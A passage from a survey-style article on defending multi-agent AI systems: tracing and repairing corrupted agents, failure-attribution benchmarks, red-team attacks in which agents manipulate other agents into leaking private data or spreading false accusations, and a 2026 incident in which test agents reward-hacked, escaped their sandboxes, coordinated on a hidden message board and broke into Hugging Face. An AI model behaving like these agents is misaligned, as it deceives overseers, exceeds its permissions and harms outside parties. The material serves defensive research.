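INFA-Guard makes no such calculation. When an agent has both labels, INFA-Guard treats it as an attacker and marks it for replacement. That makes sense for question-answering teams, where replacing an agent has few drawbacks, but it could be a poor default elsewhere.

False alarms matter more when misbehavior is rare. The usual tests include many attackers. *SAIGuard* (2026), following earlier work, places three in a team of eight. In another setting, *Catching the Infection Before It Spreads* (2026) made its diagnosis stricter, which reduced false alarms to 7.5% of clean agents but missed more infected ones. If a detector with that false-alarm rate caught nine in ten affected agents, and 10 agents out of 1,000 were affected, it would flag 9 of them along with about 74 clean agents. Replacing every flagged agent would then discard about eight clean agents for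 each affected one.

In such a system, an overseer would do better to try correction first, since it is less drastic than replacement. If a suspect misbehaves again after being corrected, and no other agent has misled it in the meantime, it is more likely to be a source, and replacing it is easier to justify.

Zhou and colleagues report how many agents and teams ended up with bad answers, but not how often INFA-Guard's detector mistook attackers for infected agents or the reverse. G-Safeguard's simpler sorting was far from perfect. When Wang and colleagues tested it against memory attacks on models it had not trained on, most of its accuracy scores were above 75%, and the lower scores were on GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3.

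### When nobody planted an attacker

Agents that misbehave by themselves don't fit either of INFA-Guard's groups well. The agents that cheated in Vaid's first round, for example, had no other agent to copy. No attacker controlled them, so they are not attackers, and they were never right, so they are not infected. A detector trained on this definition would learn to classify such agents as clean, and INFA-Guard might even copy one of them to replace another agent.

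An agent that starts out well and deviates later does count as infected, and the correction might help it, but the neighbor rule can then harm an innocent agent. Suppose every other agent in the team is innocent. The method keeps a running average of each agent's infected probability, giving the newest estimate a weight of 0.3, and treats an increase of 0.05 in this average as a warning sign. An estimate only 0.17 above the previous average is therefore enough. A sudden deviation will usually raise the estimate by more than that, so the method will label the most suspicious neighbor as a culprit it had missed. The paper sets no minimum level of suspicion for that neighbor, which might be replaced because the agent beside it went wrong alone.

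This is a fault in the rule, since graph-based detection doesn't always need an attacker. *GUARDIAN* (Zhou, Wang and Yang, 2025) also follows a team's messages over time, but it includes cases where agents repeat and amplify another agent's hallucination, a false statement that a model makes up. The agent that made the first mistake is a source by the usual definition, but calling it an attacker would be misleading. Replacing it with another copy of the same model would achieve little if that copy is just as likely to make things up.

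### When the detector lacks labeled examples

INFA-Guard has to be trained on examples that label which agents are attackers and which are infected. Zhou and colleagues generate these by planting the attackers themselves, and they acknowledge that labels may be hard to get in other settings. In a real incident, the people labeling the transcripts would have to tell attackers from infected agents themselves, which is the task the detector is meant to do.

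Training on one kind of team and deploying on another is also risky. Wang and colleagues trained G-Safeguard on conversations between GPT-4o-mini agents, and it transferred well to most other models and attacks. But tool attacks on Claude 3.5 Haiku succeeded more often with the defense than without it in all four arrangements of links between agents that they tested. In the star arrangement, the success rate rose from 16.7% to 25.0%. This may be because the detector cut off clean agents whose messages would have helped the others.

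*ACIArena* (2026), a broader comparison, supports this worry. It ran 1,356 test cases on six widely used multi-agent systems and found that defenses developed in simplified settings often fail in realistic ones. Some narrow defenses also introduced new weaknesses.

An alternative is to train a detector only on normal behavior, as Miao, Liu and colleagues (2026) do in *BlindGuard*, and have it look for agents that depart from that behavior. They report that it generalizes better than detectors trained on labeled attacks. It also avoids assuming that an attacker exists. But such a detector has no examples from which to learn how the agent that starts misbehavior differs from the agents it corrupts. An overseer relying on one would need other evidence, such as the order of events, before treating the two differently.

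## PropGuard: repairing the source and rerunning what followed

PropGuard, a defense that Yan and colleagues published in May 2026, uses the order of events to distinguish the agents that started the harm from those they corrupted. After a team of agents has finished its work, PropGuard traces how the harm spread between them and repairs the places where it entered. It then reruns the corrupted agents' work with clean inputs instead of correcting each agent individually. This assumes that an agent misled only by what it read will do better once it reads something else.

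### From a finished run to a set of sources

PropGuard first draws a graph in which each point is a state, meaning one agent in one round, so eight agents working for three rounds make 24 states. Arrows lead from each state to the same agent's next state and to the next state of any agent that used its message.

A graph neural network then gives each state a risk score between 0 and 1 using only the agents' replies, which takes little compute. The three riskiest states become starting points for an inspector, a small language model (Qwen3.5-4B) whose input also includes the messages each agent received, its memory and its tool results. From each starting point, the inspector adds neighboring states to a suspicious region one at a time until it decides to stop.

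Yan and colleagues trained the inspector on simulated attacks whose true path they knew. The reward for a finished region *H* was

λ₁ × F1(*H*) + λ₂ × Σ(*p* − γ).

F1 is high only if the region contains most of the truly harmful states and few others. The sum is over the states in the region. For each state, *p* is its risk score and γ is a fixed penalty for including it, which gives the inspector more reason to stop. The λs set the weight of each part.

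Next, GPT-4o-mini labels each state in the region as harmful or not and, if it is harmful, labels the main cause as a message, a tool, the memory or the agent itself. PropGuard keeps the harmful states and the arrows that carried harm between them. A source is a harmful state that no other harmful state leads into.

Under this definition, a source is an agent's state in a particular round, not the agent as a whole. If an agent reads a false document in the first round and repeats the claim in the next two, only its first-round state is a source. The definition also makes early diagnostic mistakes serious. Nothing comes before a first-round state, so if one is misdiagnosed as harmful, it automatically counts as a source.

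### What PropGuard repairs and what it reruns

The repair depends on the diagnosed cause. If the cause was a tool, PropGuard discards the tool's result. If it was the memory, PropGuard removes the false passages, and if it was the agent itself, PropGuard ignores the agent's old reply. In all three cases, GPT-4o-mini then writes a new reply to the original task.

The repair instructions don't cover a source whose diagnosed cause is a message, because a harmful message should come from a harmful state. An overseer who finds such a source has good reason to think the tracing missed something earlier.

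After the repairs, PropGuard follows the arrows from each source and reruns every state it reaches, in chronological order. Suppose five agents work for three rounds, and a poisoned tool result reaches agent A in round 1. A's reply misleads B and C in round 2, and C's reply misleads D in round 3. E exchanges no messages with the others and stays clean.

| Agent | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
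| A | Repaired | Rerun | Rerun |
| B | Kept | Rerun | Rerun |
| C | Kept | Rerun | Rerun |
| D | Kept | Kept | Rerun |
| E | Kept | Kept | Kept |

PropGuard repairs one state, reruns seven and keeps seven. INFA-Guard would aim to replace A and correct the replies of B, C and D, even though A's only error was trusting a poisoned tool result. PropGuard leaves A in place but doesn't fix the tool, so A could receive the same poisoned result the next time it calls the tool.

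PropGuard reruns downstream work whether or not the diagnosis labeled it harmful. If the diagnosis missed B, B would still get a clean message from A and try again. If A had also written to E, PropGuard would rerun E's later work even though E had ignored the message. Failing to identify a corrupted agent therefore does little damage, provided the graph shows how the harm reached that agent.

Repairing only the sources can save little computation. In one of Yan and colleagues' worked cases, three of eight agents pushed a wrong answer to an exam question and persuaded the rest. PropGuard repaired three of the 24 states. But one of the attackers could write to every agent, so all 16 states in the later rounds were downstream of it and had to be rerun, and only the five honest agents' first replies were kept.

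In the other case, three agents with false documents in memory argued that light fixtures are not a fixed asset in accounting. None of the three starting points picked by the risk score belonged to an attacker, and two belonged to agents that had given the right answer in every round. The inspector still found all three attackers, but PropGuard also treated one honest agent's correct first reply as a source. Judging by the communication graph, this mistake led to one unnecessary new reply but no extra reruns, because the same 12 states were already downstream of the real attackers.

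### A second source or a hidden path

A missed source does more damage. Suppose D had also read a poisoned web page in round 1, and PropGuard identified only A as a source. D's first two states are not downstream of A, so PropGuard leaves them unchanged. In round 3, D gets a sound message from C, but its context still contains its own bad replies. If D can write to B, it may mislead B again during the rerun.

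The risk of missing a source grows with the number of sources. If PropGuard had an independent 90% chance of finding each one, it would find all of them 73% of the time with three sources and 35% of the time with ten.

The inspector can easily miss a second source that was also misled by the first, even when examining it directly. Suppose A's message misled B in the same round that B received a poisoned tool result. The diagnosis records only one main cause. If it records the message, B counts as downstream of A, and the rerun gives B a clean message but the same poisoned tool result.

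PropGuard makes a different error when a false claim spreads by a path that its graph doesn't record. If A had saved its false claim in a shared file and E had read it, the graph would have no arrow from A to E. If the inspector found E's bad reply, PropGuard would treat E as a separate source. If the inspector missed the reply, the rerun would skip E, because it follows the same arrows. In either case, the file could mislead the next agent that reads it. *MAPLE-Guard* addresses part of this problem by checking memory entries, including those from other agents, whenever an agent writes, retrieves or reuses them.

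The survey *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* concludes that, in general, recovery can repair only the affected items that someone has found. It recommends recording what the overseer checked and what the overseer could not control, then testing whether copies bring the harm back.

### Results against INFA-Guard

Yan and colleagues tested PropGuard on teams of GPT-4o-mini agents arranged in a chain, a tree, a star or at random. They trained the inspector only on random layouts. The table shows the attack success rate after three rounds for two of the four layouts. The first three rows are prompt injections.

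| Attack | Chain, no defense | INFA-Guard | PropGuard | Random, no defense | INFA-Guard | PropGuard |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commonsense questions | 52.0% | 29.7% | 16.0% | 44.7% | 28.7% | 18.3% |
| Exam questions | 40.7% | 15.3% | 12.3% | 44.3% | 17.7% | 12.3% |
| Competition mathematics | 24.7% | 24.3% | 8.0% | 26.7% | 21.7% | 6.0% |
| Tool attack | 44.0% | 20.0% | 6.3% | 48.3% | 17.7% | 7.3% |
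| Memory attack | 29.3% | 10.3% | 6.7% | 45.7% | 12.3% | 7.7% |

PropGuard also did better than INFA-Guard on every attack in the tree and the star. For tool attacks, PropGuard's rates were 8.0% in the tree and 9.0% in the star, compared with 20.3% and 18.3% for INFA-Guard.

As with INFA-Guard, some of the gains may come from fixing ordinary mistakes, especially in mathematics. A rerun gives agents a second attempt at a hard problem as well as cleaner messages.

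Poisoned agents were also unusually easy to identify in the memory tests. A clean agent's memory held only the question, and GPT-4o-mini's diagnosis instructions were to treat agents with extra passages as probably poisoned. Agents in real use keep many kinds of notes, and cleaning can destroy the useful ones, as it often did in *MemSecBench*.

The results first reported for INFA-Guard make its comparison with PropGuard harder to trust. Zhou and colleagues tested INFA-Guard on GPT-4o-mini agents in random layouts and reported that tool attacks succeeded 2.1% of the time and memory attacks 6.1%. Yan and colleagues ran the same defense and measured 17.7% and 12.3%. INFA-Guard would beat PropGuard on both attacks if the original figures were used. The tests can't have been identical, since tool attacks without any defense succeeded 67.5% of the time in the first paper and 48.3% in the second.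 But the lower rate in the second paper would suggest a better result for INFA-Guard there, so it doesn't explain why the defense did so much worse.

### Detection and treatment

Even a perfect reproduction of INFA-Guard would not show that repairing the sources and rerunning the agents they corrupted is the better treatment, because the two defenses also differ in when they act and how they find suspects. INFA-Guard acts after every round, while PropGuard waits until the end. INFA-Guard's detector uses only the messages between agents. PropGuard's inspector also checks the agents' memories and tool results, where two of the attacks begin.

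PropGuard's ablations suggest that this extra evidence matters a great deal. They used the random layout, with commonsense questions for the prompt injections.

| Version | Prompt injection | Tool attack | Memory attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full PropGuard | 18.3% | 7.3% | 7.7% |
| Cuts suspects off instead of repairing and rerunning | 22.7% | 10.3% | 11.3% |
| No separate diagnosis | 24.3% | 12.0% | 13.7% |
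| Inspector without its special training | 26.7% | 14.7% | 16.7% |
| Sees replies only | 33.7% | 23.0% | 25.7% |

The second row is the most useful for judging the treatment. With PropGuard's detection but no repair, tool attacks succeeded 10.3% of the time, compared with 17.7% for INFA-Guard. PropGuard therefore keeps about 7 points of its 10-point advantage over INFA-Guard when it only cuts suspects off, and repair and rerunning add the other 3. For memory attacks, it keeps 1 point, and repair and rerunning add nearly 4.

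Repair matters more for the team's final answer. Under tool attack, most of the team resisted in 96.7% of tasks with the full method and 86.7% when agents were cut off instead. Cutting agents off from the team keeps them from spreading harm but also from contributing.

None of these versions repairs the converts directly. Neither paper includes a fair test, which would take the sources and converts that one detector found and compare rerunning the converts with correcting their replies.

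PropGuard is also more work to set up and run. Training the inspector took about ten hours on eight H100 processors and required simulated attacks with a known path. Yan and colleagues describe the extra running time as moderate, though simpler graph-based defenses were faster. But their agents wrote short answers over three rounds, and rerunning several days of work by a software team would take far longer.

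### Do converts recover once the source is gone?

PropGuard assumes that converts behave well when their inputs are clean. Magistrali and Shani (2026) tested a related idea in *Aligned Alone, Misaligned Together*, without rerunning anything. Twelve agents on the small model Llama-3.1-8B repeatedly chose whether to escalate or dismiss a security alert, and were rewarded for matching their partner. The researchers replaced six of them with agents that always chose to dismiss. Once at least three quarters of the honest agents had chosen to dismiss for three rounds in a row, the researchers dealt with the six sources and left the converts' memories alone.

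They tried replacing the sources with fresh agents, making them honest in place, and removing them. On average, all three treatments returned dismissals to roughly their level before the attack, but individual runs varied. The final dismissal rate was within five percentage points of its starting level in all four runs where the sources were replaced, three of the four where they were made honest, and one of the four where they were removed. All four removal runs later crossed the three-quarters threshold again.

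Four runs per treatment are too few to rank the treatments, and the relapses may be due to chance, since some populations with no attackers also crossed the threshold. The design also helped the agents recover, because each remembered only its last five exchanges and the sources' influence soon dropped out of memory. A corrupted agent that keeps its whole history, or has saved the bad idea in a file, would need the cleaner start that a rerun is meant to provide.

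### Emails, deletions and other actions a rerun can't reverse

Suppose that before PropGuard acted, B had emailed the false result to a customer and C had deleted a file because of it. After the rerun, B and C may both answer correctly, but the customer still has the email and the file is still gone. *Revisable by Design* (2026) makes the general point that a system can always cut an agent's context back to an earlier point but can only partly reverse what the agent has done to the outside world. Yan and colleagues scored answers and didn't measure lasting effects like these.

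Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for restoring an earlier state exactly. The system must have a full record of that state, the agent must already have the authority to restore it, and no outsider can have seen, received or acted on the change. B's email fails the last condition, so the best anyone can do is send a correction. C's deletion may meet all three if somebody saved a copy of the file.

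Restoring a saved copy can still do harm. When Waghmare and Sufi restored a file that a colleague had edited since it was saved, they erased the colleague's edits. Merging the two versions worked if the edits were in separate paragraphs, but overlapping edits needed a separate decision.

A rerun can also repeat the damage. If B restarts from a point before the email, it may send another one. *Safe to Resume?* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested 96 workflows that made payments, sent messages or changed resources by deliberately interrupting each one between the action and the record of it. When the system acted before recording, which risks repeating the action, recovery failed in 90 of the 96. When it recorded first, which risks skipping an action that never happened, recovery failed in 93.

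According to *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026), a retry is safe only if there is evidence that the action didn't happen, if doing it twice has no further effect, or if the receiving service discards duplicates. Discarding duplicates can fail with agents, because a restored agent may word its request slightly differently and the service may treat it as new. A rerun may also differ from the original in other ways. Wu, Li and colleagues found that repeating the work from a saved point changed the result in a way that mattered to the task in 67.7% of 1,735 ordinary task runs. Rerunning an agent corrupted by another is meant to change some of its work, but it may also change work that was sound.

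An overseer therefore needs a list of what each misled agent did outside the team before rerunning anything, and finding the source doesn't produce that list. In the example, A took no actions outside the team, but two of the agents it misled did. *Always-On Agents* (2026) found that only 27 of 435 works on long-running agents offered any form of rollback, and none of the 27 reported how often recovery succeeded.

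Actions are easier to undo if the system prepares for it in advance. In *CoAgent* (2026), a system for agents that work at the same time, each tool saves the information needed to reverse a change before making it. Emails and payments can't be reversed, so the system holds them until every agent earlier in the order has finalized its work. A similar hold on B's email would have given PropGuard time to find the poisoned tool result before the email went out, but the customer would have waited longer for a reply.

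## Tracing a failure back to the agent that began it

Researchers trained INFA-Guard and PropGuard to recognize the source of misbehavior by using simulated attacks, in which they knew which agents they had corrupted. In ordinary use nobody plants the fault, so an overseer must work out from a failed task and a log which agent needs which treatment. Automatic methods are much less accurate at this for natural failures than for planted ones, and the agent they flag may not be the source.

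### The Who&When benchmark

Research on automating this search grew quickly in 2025 after Zhang, Yin and colleagues released Who&When, a collection of 184 logs from agent teams that failed their tasks. The tasks were questions that required web searches and several steps of reasoning. Of the logs, 126 come from teams that a program assembled, one for each question. The other 58 come from Magentic-One, a hand-built team of five agents.

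Each log has a label identifying the agent that made the decisive error and the step where it happened. The decisive error is the earliest mistake whose correction would have made the task succeed.

The corrected run never happened, so three experts judged how it would have gone by following each agent's reasoning and checking the websites the agents had used. This took them 84 hours, or about 27 minutes per log. Each expert was unsure of 15% to 30% of the labels at first, and the three discussed these until they agreed. The labels are still careful opinions, so a method that disagrees with one may occasionally be right.

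The researchers then had GPT-4o look for the decisive error in three ways. It read the whole log at once, read one step at a time until it found a mistake, or repeatedly judged which half of the log contained the mistake. The figures below are averages over both kinds of team and over runs with and without the correct answer to the question.

| Way of reading the log | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|
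| Whole log at once | 53.5% | 8.7% |
| One step at a time | 32.1% | 14.2% |
| Halving the log | 40.5% | 13.6% |
| Random guess | 20.6% | 11.6% |

Reading the whole log was the best way to identify the agent that began a failure, probably because it showed how all the agents behaved, but it was worse than guessing at identifying the step where it began. In Magentic-One's longest logs, which had 93 to 130 steps, all three methods had close to zero accuracy in identifying the step.

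An overseer who knows only which agent began the failure can still isolate that agent. To rerun the work as PropGuard does, the overseer also needs to know the step where the failure began, because a rerun that starts after that step keeps the error.

The methods were more useful in aggregate. Each method attributed more of Magentic-One's failures to the web-browsing agent than to any other agent, and so did the experts. An overseer could use such totals to decide which role to improve, but not to determine which agent was at fault in any one run.

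### Accuracy in late 2026

Newer models do better even with a simple request. *A Mechanistic Study of Automated Failure Attribution in LLM-based Agentic Systems* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2026) tested several on part of Who&When. On Magentic-One's logs, Claude Opus 5 named the right agent 82% of the time and the right step 36% of the time. GPT-4o's best figures in 2025 were 57% and 12%, which it reached by reading the whole log to name the agent and then checking that agent's steps one at a time. Judging by the percentages, the newer test used only 28 of these logs, so its results are rough.

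*DeFA* (Deng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports some of the highest scores on the full collection. Its method uses a model to link each step to the earlier ones it used, mark steps that may break the task's requirements, and follow each suspected error forward and backward. In one log, a browsing agent fetched a table of film rankings, an assistant overlooked a film when comparing two lists, and a later step gave the answer as five films instead of six. Following the links back from the wrong total led to the assistant's comparison. It also showed that the browsing agent was not at fault, because its table included the missing film.

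Two other collections of natural failures are harder. *Seeing the Whole Elephant* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces TraceElephant, which records what each agent read as well as what it wrote and keeps the systems available for reruns. *LongRCA Bench* (Zhang, Feng and colleagues, 2026) collects 1,140 much longer runs and introduces a tracing method, RCTA. For comparison, the last row of the table covers a sample of Who&When Pro, a later collection in which researchers planted the errors.

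| Collection | Faults | Average steps | Method | Right agent | Right step |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who&When | Natural | 22 | DeFA | 72.3% | 52.7% |
| TraceElephant | Natural | 27 | Full logs and reruns | 66.7% | 33.3% |
| LongRCA Bench | Natural | 156 | RCTA | 51.1% | 24.1% |
| Who&When Pro | Planted | 8 | DeFA | 85.4% | 80.3% |

Length may explain part of the difference between planted and natural faults, but planted faults also seem easier to spot. *RecordRoute* (Duan, Li and colleagues, 2026) trained one method on each kind. The method found the exact step in 90.9% of planted cases and 27.1% of TraceElephant's natural ones, but it had far more planted examples to learn from. It still found 86.8% of the planted faults after the researchers hid the words carrying the content, which suggests that planted faults stand out by their form. On planted faults in agent software it had not trained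 on, it scored 49.0%, slightly worse than always choosing the last step.

A shortlist of steps is more reliable than a single answer. In 126 natural failures from Who&When, the first choice of Duan and colleagues' method was right 37.5% of the time, but its top three choices included the right step 77.8% of the time. Those logs averaged only nine steps, so three random choices would have included it about a third of the time.

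People also often disagree about where a failure began. When two people independently labeled the same run for LongRCA Bench, they chose the same agent 66% of the time and the same step 40% of the time. Experts then settled the disagreements and dropped cases that stayed ambiguous. Some failures probably have no single origin that careful readers would all choose. RCTA's 51% accuracy in identifying the agent is only 11 points above the 40% it would score by always naming the most commonly responsible role in each kind of task.

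Early errors matter most for finding the agent that started the misbehavior, but they can be the hardest to locate. In TraceElephant's runs of Magentic-One, Chen and colleagues found the right step for 8% of the errors in the first third of a run and 52% of those in the last third. A bad plan often has no visible effect until later work fails. The agent that starts the misbehavior must act before the agents it corrupts, so a method that mainly finds late errors will tend to identify a corrupted agent instead.

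Tracing may become more accurate even without better models. Zheng and colleagues trained probes to identify the faulty step from small models' internal activity. On the shorter logs, Qwen 7B named the right step at most 14% of the time with any of three prompts, while a probe on the same model found it 48% of the time. But training the probe required labeled failures, which take a lot of work to produce.

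Whether this accuracy is good enough depends on what the overseer plans to do. If leaving a source in place does four times as much harm as replacing an agent that needed only a correction, the rule for choosing between replacement and correction favors replacing a suspect when the probability that it is the source is above 20%. All the figures for naming the agent are above that threshold. If the harms are reversed, the threshold is 80%, and none of the methods in the table reaches it on natural failures. These figures are averages, so an overseer with strong evidence in a particular case could be more confident.

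### When the agent with the decisive error is not the source

Suppose one agent invents a sales figure, a second agent that is supposed to check it approves it, and a third puts it in a report. Chen and colleagues would label the checker as responsible, because the team could still have avoided the failure until the checker missed the error. The rules of Who&When and LongRCA Bench would instead assign responsibility to the agent that invented the figure.

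An overseer who took the label "responsible agent" to mean the source of the misbehavior might therefore replace the checker and leave in place the agent that invented the figure. That agent may have corrupted the checker by persuading it, or the checker may have failed on its own by approving the figure without looking at it. Repairing the checker may still be the most valuable fix, since a working checker would stop false figures from any agent.

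Zhang, Feng and colleagues' rule for handovers comes closer to separating the agent that starts a failure from the agents it corrupts. If an instruction already contains the decisive error and the recipient carries it out, they label the instruction. They label the recipient's step only if the recipient introduced the error, for example by departing from a sound instruction. To apply this rule, RCTA finds the last instruction a suspect agent received before acting and compares it with what the agent did.

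*CoLFA* (Luo, Ling and Fang, 2026) also follows handoffs, working backward from the final result. In four tests, it found the right step 2 to 3 percentage points more often than the most accurate of ten other methods, while processing 66% to 90% less text. To keep the input short, CoLFA stops following most agents after one link. RCTA likewise adds only the nearest instruction. Either method could miss a source several handoffs back and identify an intermediate agent instead.

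These benchmarks all score a single agent and step. An overseer who wants to treat corrupted agents differently also needs a list of them, and the benchmarks don't test whether a method can produce one. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) suggests extending the usual formula to chains with several interacting causes.

The survey's formula also starts the search only if the final result is bad. When Vaid's coding agents cheated and passed the visible tests, the result looked like a success, so the search would never have started. The errors in these benchmarks are mostly honest mistakes, so the benchmarks can't show whether misconduct is easier or harder to trace. It may be easier because a forbidden action can break an explicit rule, or harder if the agent disguises it.

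### Recording where each claim came from

A system can also record the history of information as it spreads. Xie, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *From Spark to Fire*, do this with a genealogy graph, in which each point is one claim with its author and time, and the links show which claims support or contradict others. Software placed between the agents handles every message in four stages:

1. It splits the message into separate claims and compares each with claims it has already confirmed. A claim that follows from them passes, a claim that contradicts them fails, and anything else counts as uncertain.
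2. A policy decides which uncertain claims to check. The fastest setting checks none and forwards them with a warning tag. The middle setting checks those from agents that combine results or make decisions. The strict setting checks them all.
3. The checker searches for outside evidence, and a language model judges the claim. True claims join the confirmed part of the graph, while unresolved ones keep their tag.
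4. If any claim failed, the software sends the message back with the contrary evidence and asks the author to rewrite it. After a limited number of attempts, it removes claims that still fail and forwards the rest.

Suppose a researcher agent writes that a supplier is in Rotterdam and delivers in four days. The graph already contains the supplier's location, so that claim passes. The delivery time is uncertain, and under the fastest setting it is passed on with a tag. A planner agent then schedules a launch around it. If the contract actually promises nine days, an investigator can use the graph to trace the error from the schedule back to the researcher, even if the planner never said where the number came from.

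Experimental evidence supports the middle setting's focus on central agents. In LangGraph, a system with one coordinator and several workers, a false claim spread to every agent when it was planted with the coordinator, but to about 10% of them when it was planted with a worker. Two sources with the same fault can therefore call for responses of different urgency, depending on their positions in the system.

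Xie and colleagues report that the defense kept a planted false claim out of the final product in at least 89% of runs. That figure is the average for the weakest of the three settings, across three agent systems and three wordings of the claim. The lowest result in that setting was 58%, in LangGraph, when the claim appeared as company policy. The average also includes a plainly worded claim that seldom succeeded even without a defense. The other two wordings disguised the claim, and without the defense they reached the final product in 77% to 100% of runs on these systems. The weakest setting kept these disguised versions out about 86% of the time.

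The defense must also act on the record to be effective. With screening on but blocking and rewriting turned off, it kept the claim out in only 3% of runs. The strict setting used nearly three times as much text per successful task as the fastest one.

These results measure only prevention, because Xie and colleagues tested only the live defense. They propose that an investigator could run old logs through the same stages to find the agent that first introduced a claim, but they did not test this. The graph also tracks only statements that software can judge true or false. Enthusiasm for a number that carries a hidden bias contains no false statement, so an investigator would have no claim to trace through the graph.

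### Messages that lose their origin

Requests can be harder to trace than claims because an agent may turn someone else's request into its own. Microsoft Research's *Red-teaming a network of agents* (2026) describes attacks on an internal platform where more than 100 agents, each acting for a person, used forums, private messages and a marketplace. The agents ran on models ranging from GPT-4o to the GPT-5 class and had weeks of shared history.

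In one attack, an agent called Alice told a second agent, Charlie, that Charlie was an "onboarding buddy" for a third, Bob, and should report back on Bob's setup. Charlie wrote its own friendly questionnaire instead of forwarding Alice's message, and over five messages Bob disclosed its owner's medical schedule, pharmacy, disability accommodation and emergency contact. Charlie passed the answers to Alice.

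Alice does not appear in Bob's log. An overseer with only that log would identify Charlie as the source and might replace it, leaving Alice free to recruit another agent. The overseer would need Charlie's log to see Alice's earlier message. PropGuard defines a source as a harmful state that no other harmful state leads into, so it would also identify the wrong source if the link from Alice to Charlie were missing.

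The most active agent may not be the one that started the misbehavior, either. In another attack, Alice persuaded Bob to post a false accusation and nudged a few other agents to support it. The post drew 299 comments from 42 agents, and some agents invented further evidence. Bob wrote 108 of the comments, so an investigator who counted posts would have suspected Bob. Alice never posted, and nothing in the forum connected Alice to the accusation.

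A third attack sent a self-copying request through six agents and back to the first. By then every agent had received the request from another agent, so an overseer who saw only recent messages could not have told which agent had received it first.

These are case studies, and Microsoft Research does not say how often such chains occur in normal use. The investigators also already knew where each chain began, because they had played the attacker. They recommend clear records of which agent sent what to whom, and tracing across agents, because no single agent sees the whole path.

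### What tracing requires

| Requirement | What it allows | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Full logs of what agents read and wrote | Separating an inherited idea from a new one | A convert looks like a source |
| Stable identities | Connecting all the actions of one agent | One source looks like several, or several look like one |
| The ability to rerun | Testing whether a step made the difference | The overseer has to guess at the alternative |

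Failures are harder to trace when logs contain only the agents' outputs. When Chen and colleagues removed the agents' inputs and the description of the system, accuracy in identifying the responsible agent fell from 66% to 54%, and accuracy in identifying the step fell from 30% to 17%. They also judged that at least 21% of the cases in Who&When, which contains only outputs, don't allow a reliable answer. An output can show that an agent stated a false figure, but the overseer needs the input to see whether another agent supplied it. The overseer also needs records of shared files and unintended network paths, because agents can pass information through those too.

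Genealogy graphs need somewhat less than this. They can start from the messages alone, if the messages are complete and the software can recognize a reworded claim. They also need a trusted standard for judging claims. If a false claim gets into the confirmed part of the graph, the software will reject true claims that contradict it and may send them back to honest agents for correction.

In another of Microsoft Research's attacks, one attacker ran three accounts with official-sounding names, and each told the victim to confirm its story with the other two. The victim's log would show three separate sources agreeing. The timing was a clue, since in one case three messages arrived within eight seconds, but an overseer would need something like registration records to be sure that one attacker ran all three accounts. An overseer could also mistake several agents for one when many copies share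 a name, and the log then can't show which copy misbehaved first.

If the logs and agent identities are reliable, investigators can test a suspected cause by rerunning the system. Chen and colleagues tested a method that proposes likely errors, restarts the system from those points and checks what would have happened without the errors. This raised accuracy in identifying the faulty step from 30.3% to 33.3%, but hardly changed accuracy in identifying the responsible agent. The small gain is unsurprising because most of their tests replayed only a single step.

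A single rerun can also mislead, because agents don't always act the same way twice. Suppose a team succeeds in 20% of reruns even with the suspected mistake left in. Then a correction that does nothing still has a one in five chance of being followed by a success. Several reruns with the correction and several without it would be a fairer test. For work that takes days, or that depended on a web page that has since changed, the overseer may have to rely on the logs.

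## The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI agents

In the summer of 2026, three investigators had to do this kind of tracing on a real incident. OpenAI had been testing how well its models could hack, and agents in the test broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI then let outside staff from the evaluator METR and the safety research group Redwood Research investigate. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) reports that roughly 1,200 agents that should have worked alone shared a message board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack.

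### How a test turned into an attack

The test, ExploitGym, has 898 tasks. In each, an agent must break into a program through a specific flaw and bring back a hidden piece of text, the flag, as proof. Some tasks are impossible because the given flaw can't be used this way. According to OpenAI, 198 of the tasks had never been solved by any of its models.

Starting on July 7, OpenAI launched tens of thousands of agents. Each had its own sandbox without internet access, but they all installed software from the same internal server. Some discovered they could leave notes for one another there. Most of these agents had impossible tasks and were looking for a way to cheat.

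Within hours, the agents had worked out how to produce the flag for any task. But some had read the paper describing ExploitGym, and they believed the scorer would also check their transcripts and fail any agent that hadn't used the intended flaw. OpenAI's version made no such check, so they could have passed by submitting the flags they already had. Instead they spent days trying to find out how the scorer worked, hoping Hugging Face held records that explained it. They used exposed credentials (passwords and access keys) and a series of security flaws to reach the internet and then Hugging Face's internal systems.

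| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| May 12 | During training, an agent leaves a note on the server asking others for a missing file. A message board grows from such notes. |
| July 6 | OpenAI replaces the server after an outage, which erases the board. |
| July 8 | New agents start two more boards, about five hours apart. The later one becomes the main board. |
| July 9 | The founder of the main board asks for Hugging Face credentials and passes its notes to a successor. |
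| July 10 | An agent finds working credentials and posts them. |
| July 11 | The same agent gets data out of a Hugging Face server, and hundreds of agents join the attack. |
| July 12 | Many agents, including the main coordinators, stop at the same moment. |
| July 13 | Hugging Face shuts out the remaining agents. |
| July 20 | OpenAI connects the attack to its own agents. |

### Tracing 70,000 messages

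OpenAI gave the investigators a copy of the main board, which held more than 70,000 messages and files. It also gave them about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' reasoning. The investigators matched messages to the agents that wrote and read them. To check how complete the transcripts were, they picked 100 messages at random. They found the exact action that wrote the message in 93 cases, and probably the right agent in six more. They estimate that the transcripts cover a little over 90% of the agents' activity on the board.

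On their first two visits, the investigators had about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had selected by searching for signs of the break-in. OpenAI later estimated that these covered only about 30% of the relevant activity. The partial records led the investigators to think that PHASEONE, a word that kept appearing in messages, meant a stage of a project. With the fuller set, they learned that it was an agent's name and usually referred to the agent that had organized much of the board's work.

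OpenAI supplied the computing credits for the analysis, which used about $400,000 worth, or roughly $300 per transcript. Three people couldn't read that much text in six days, so agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol did most of the reading. These agents often adopted the viewpoint of the agent they were reading about, and they made errors that the investigators didn't catch for some time. About 5% of the agents in the attack had also run on GPT-5.6 Sol. Wijk and colleagues noticed no lies in the model's analysis but could not rule them out.

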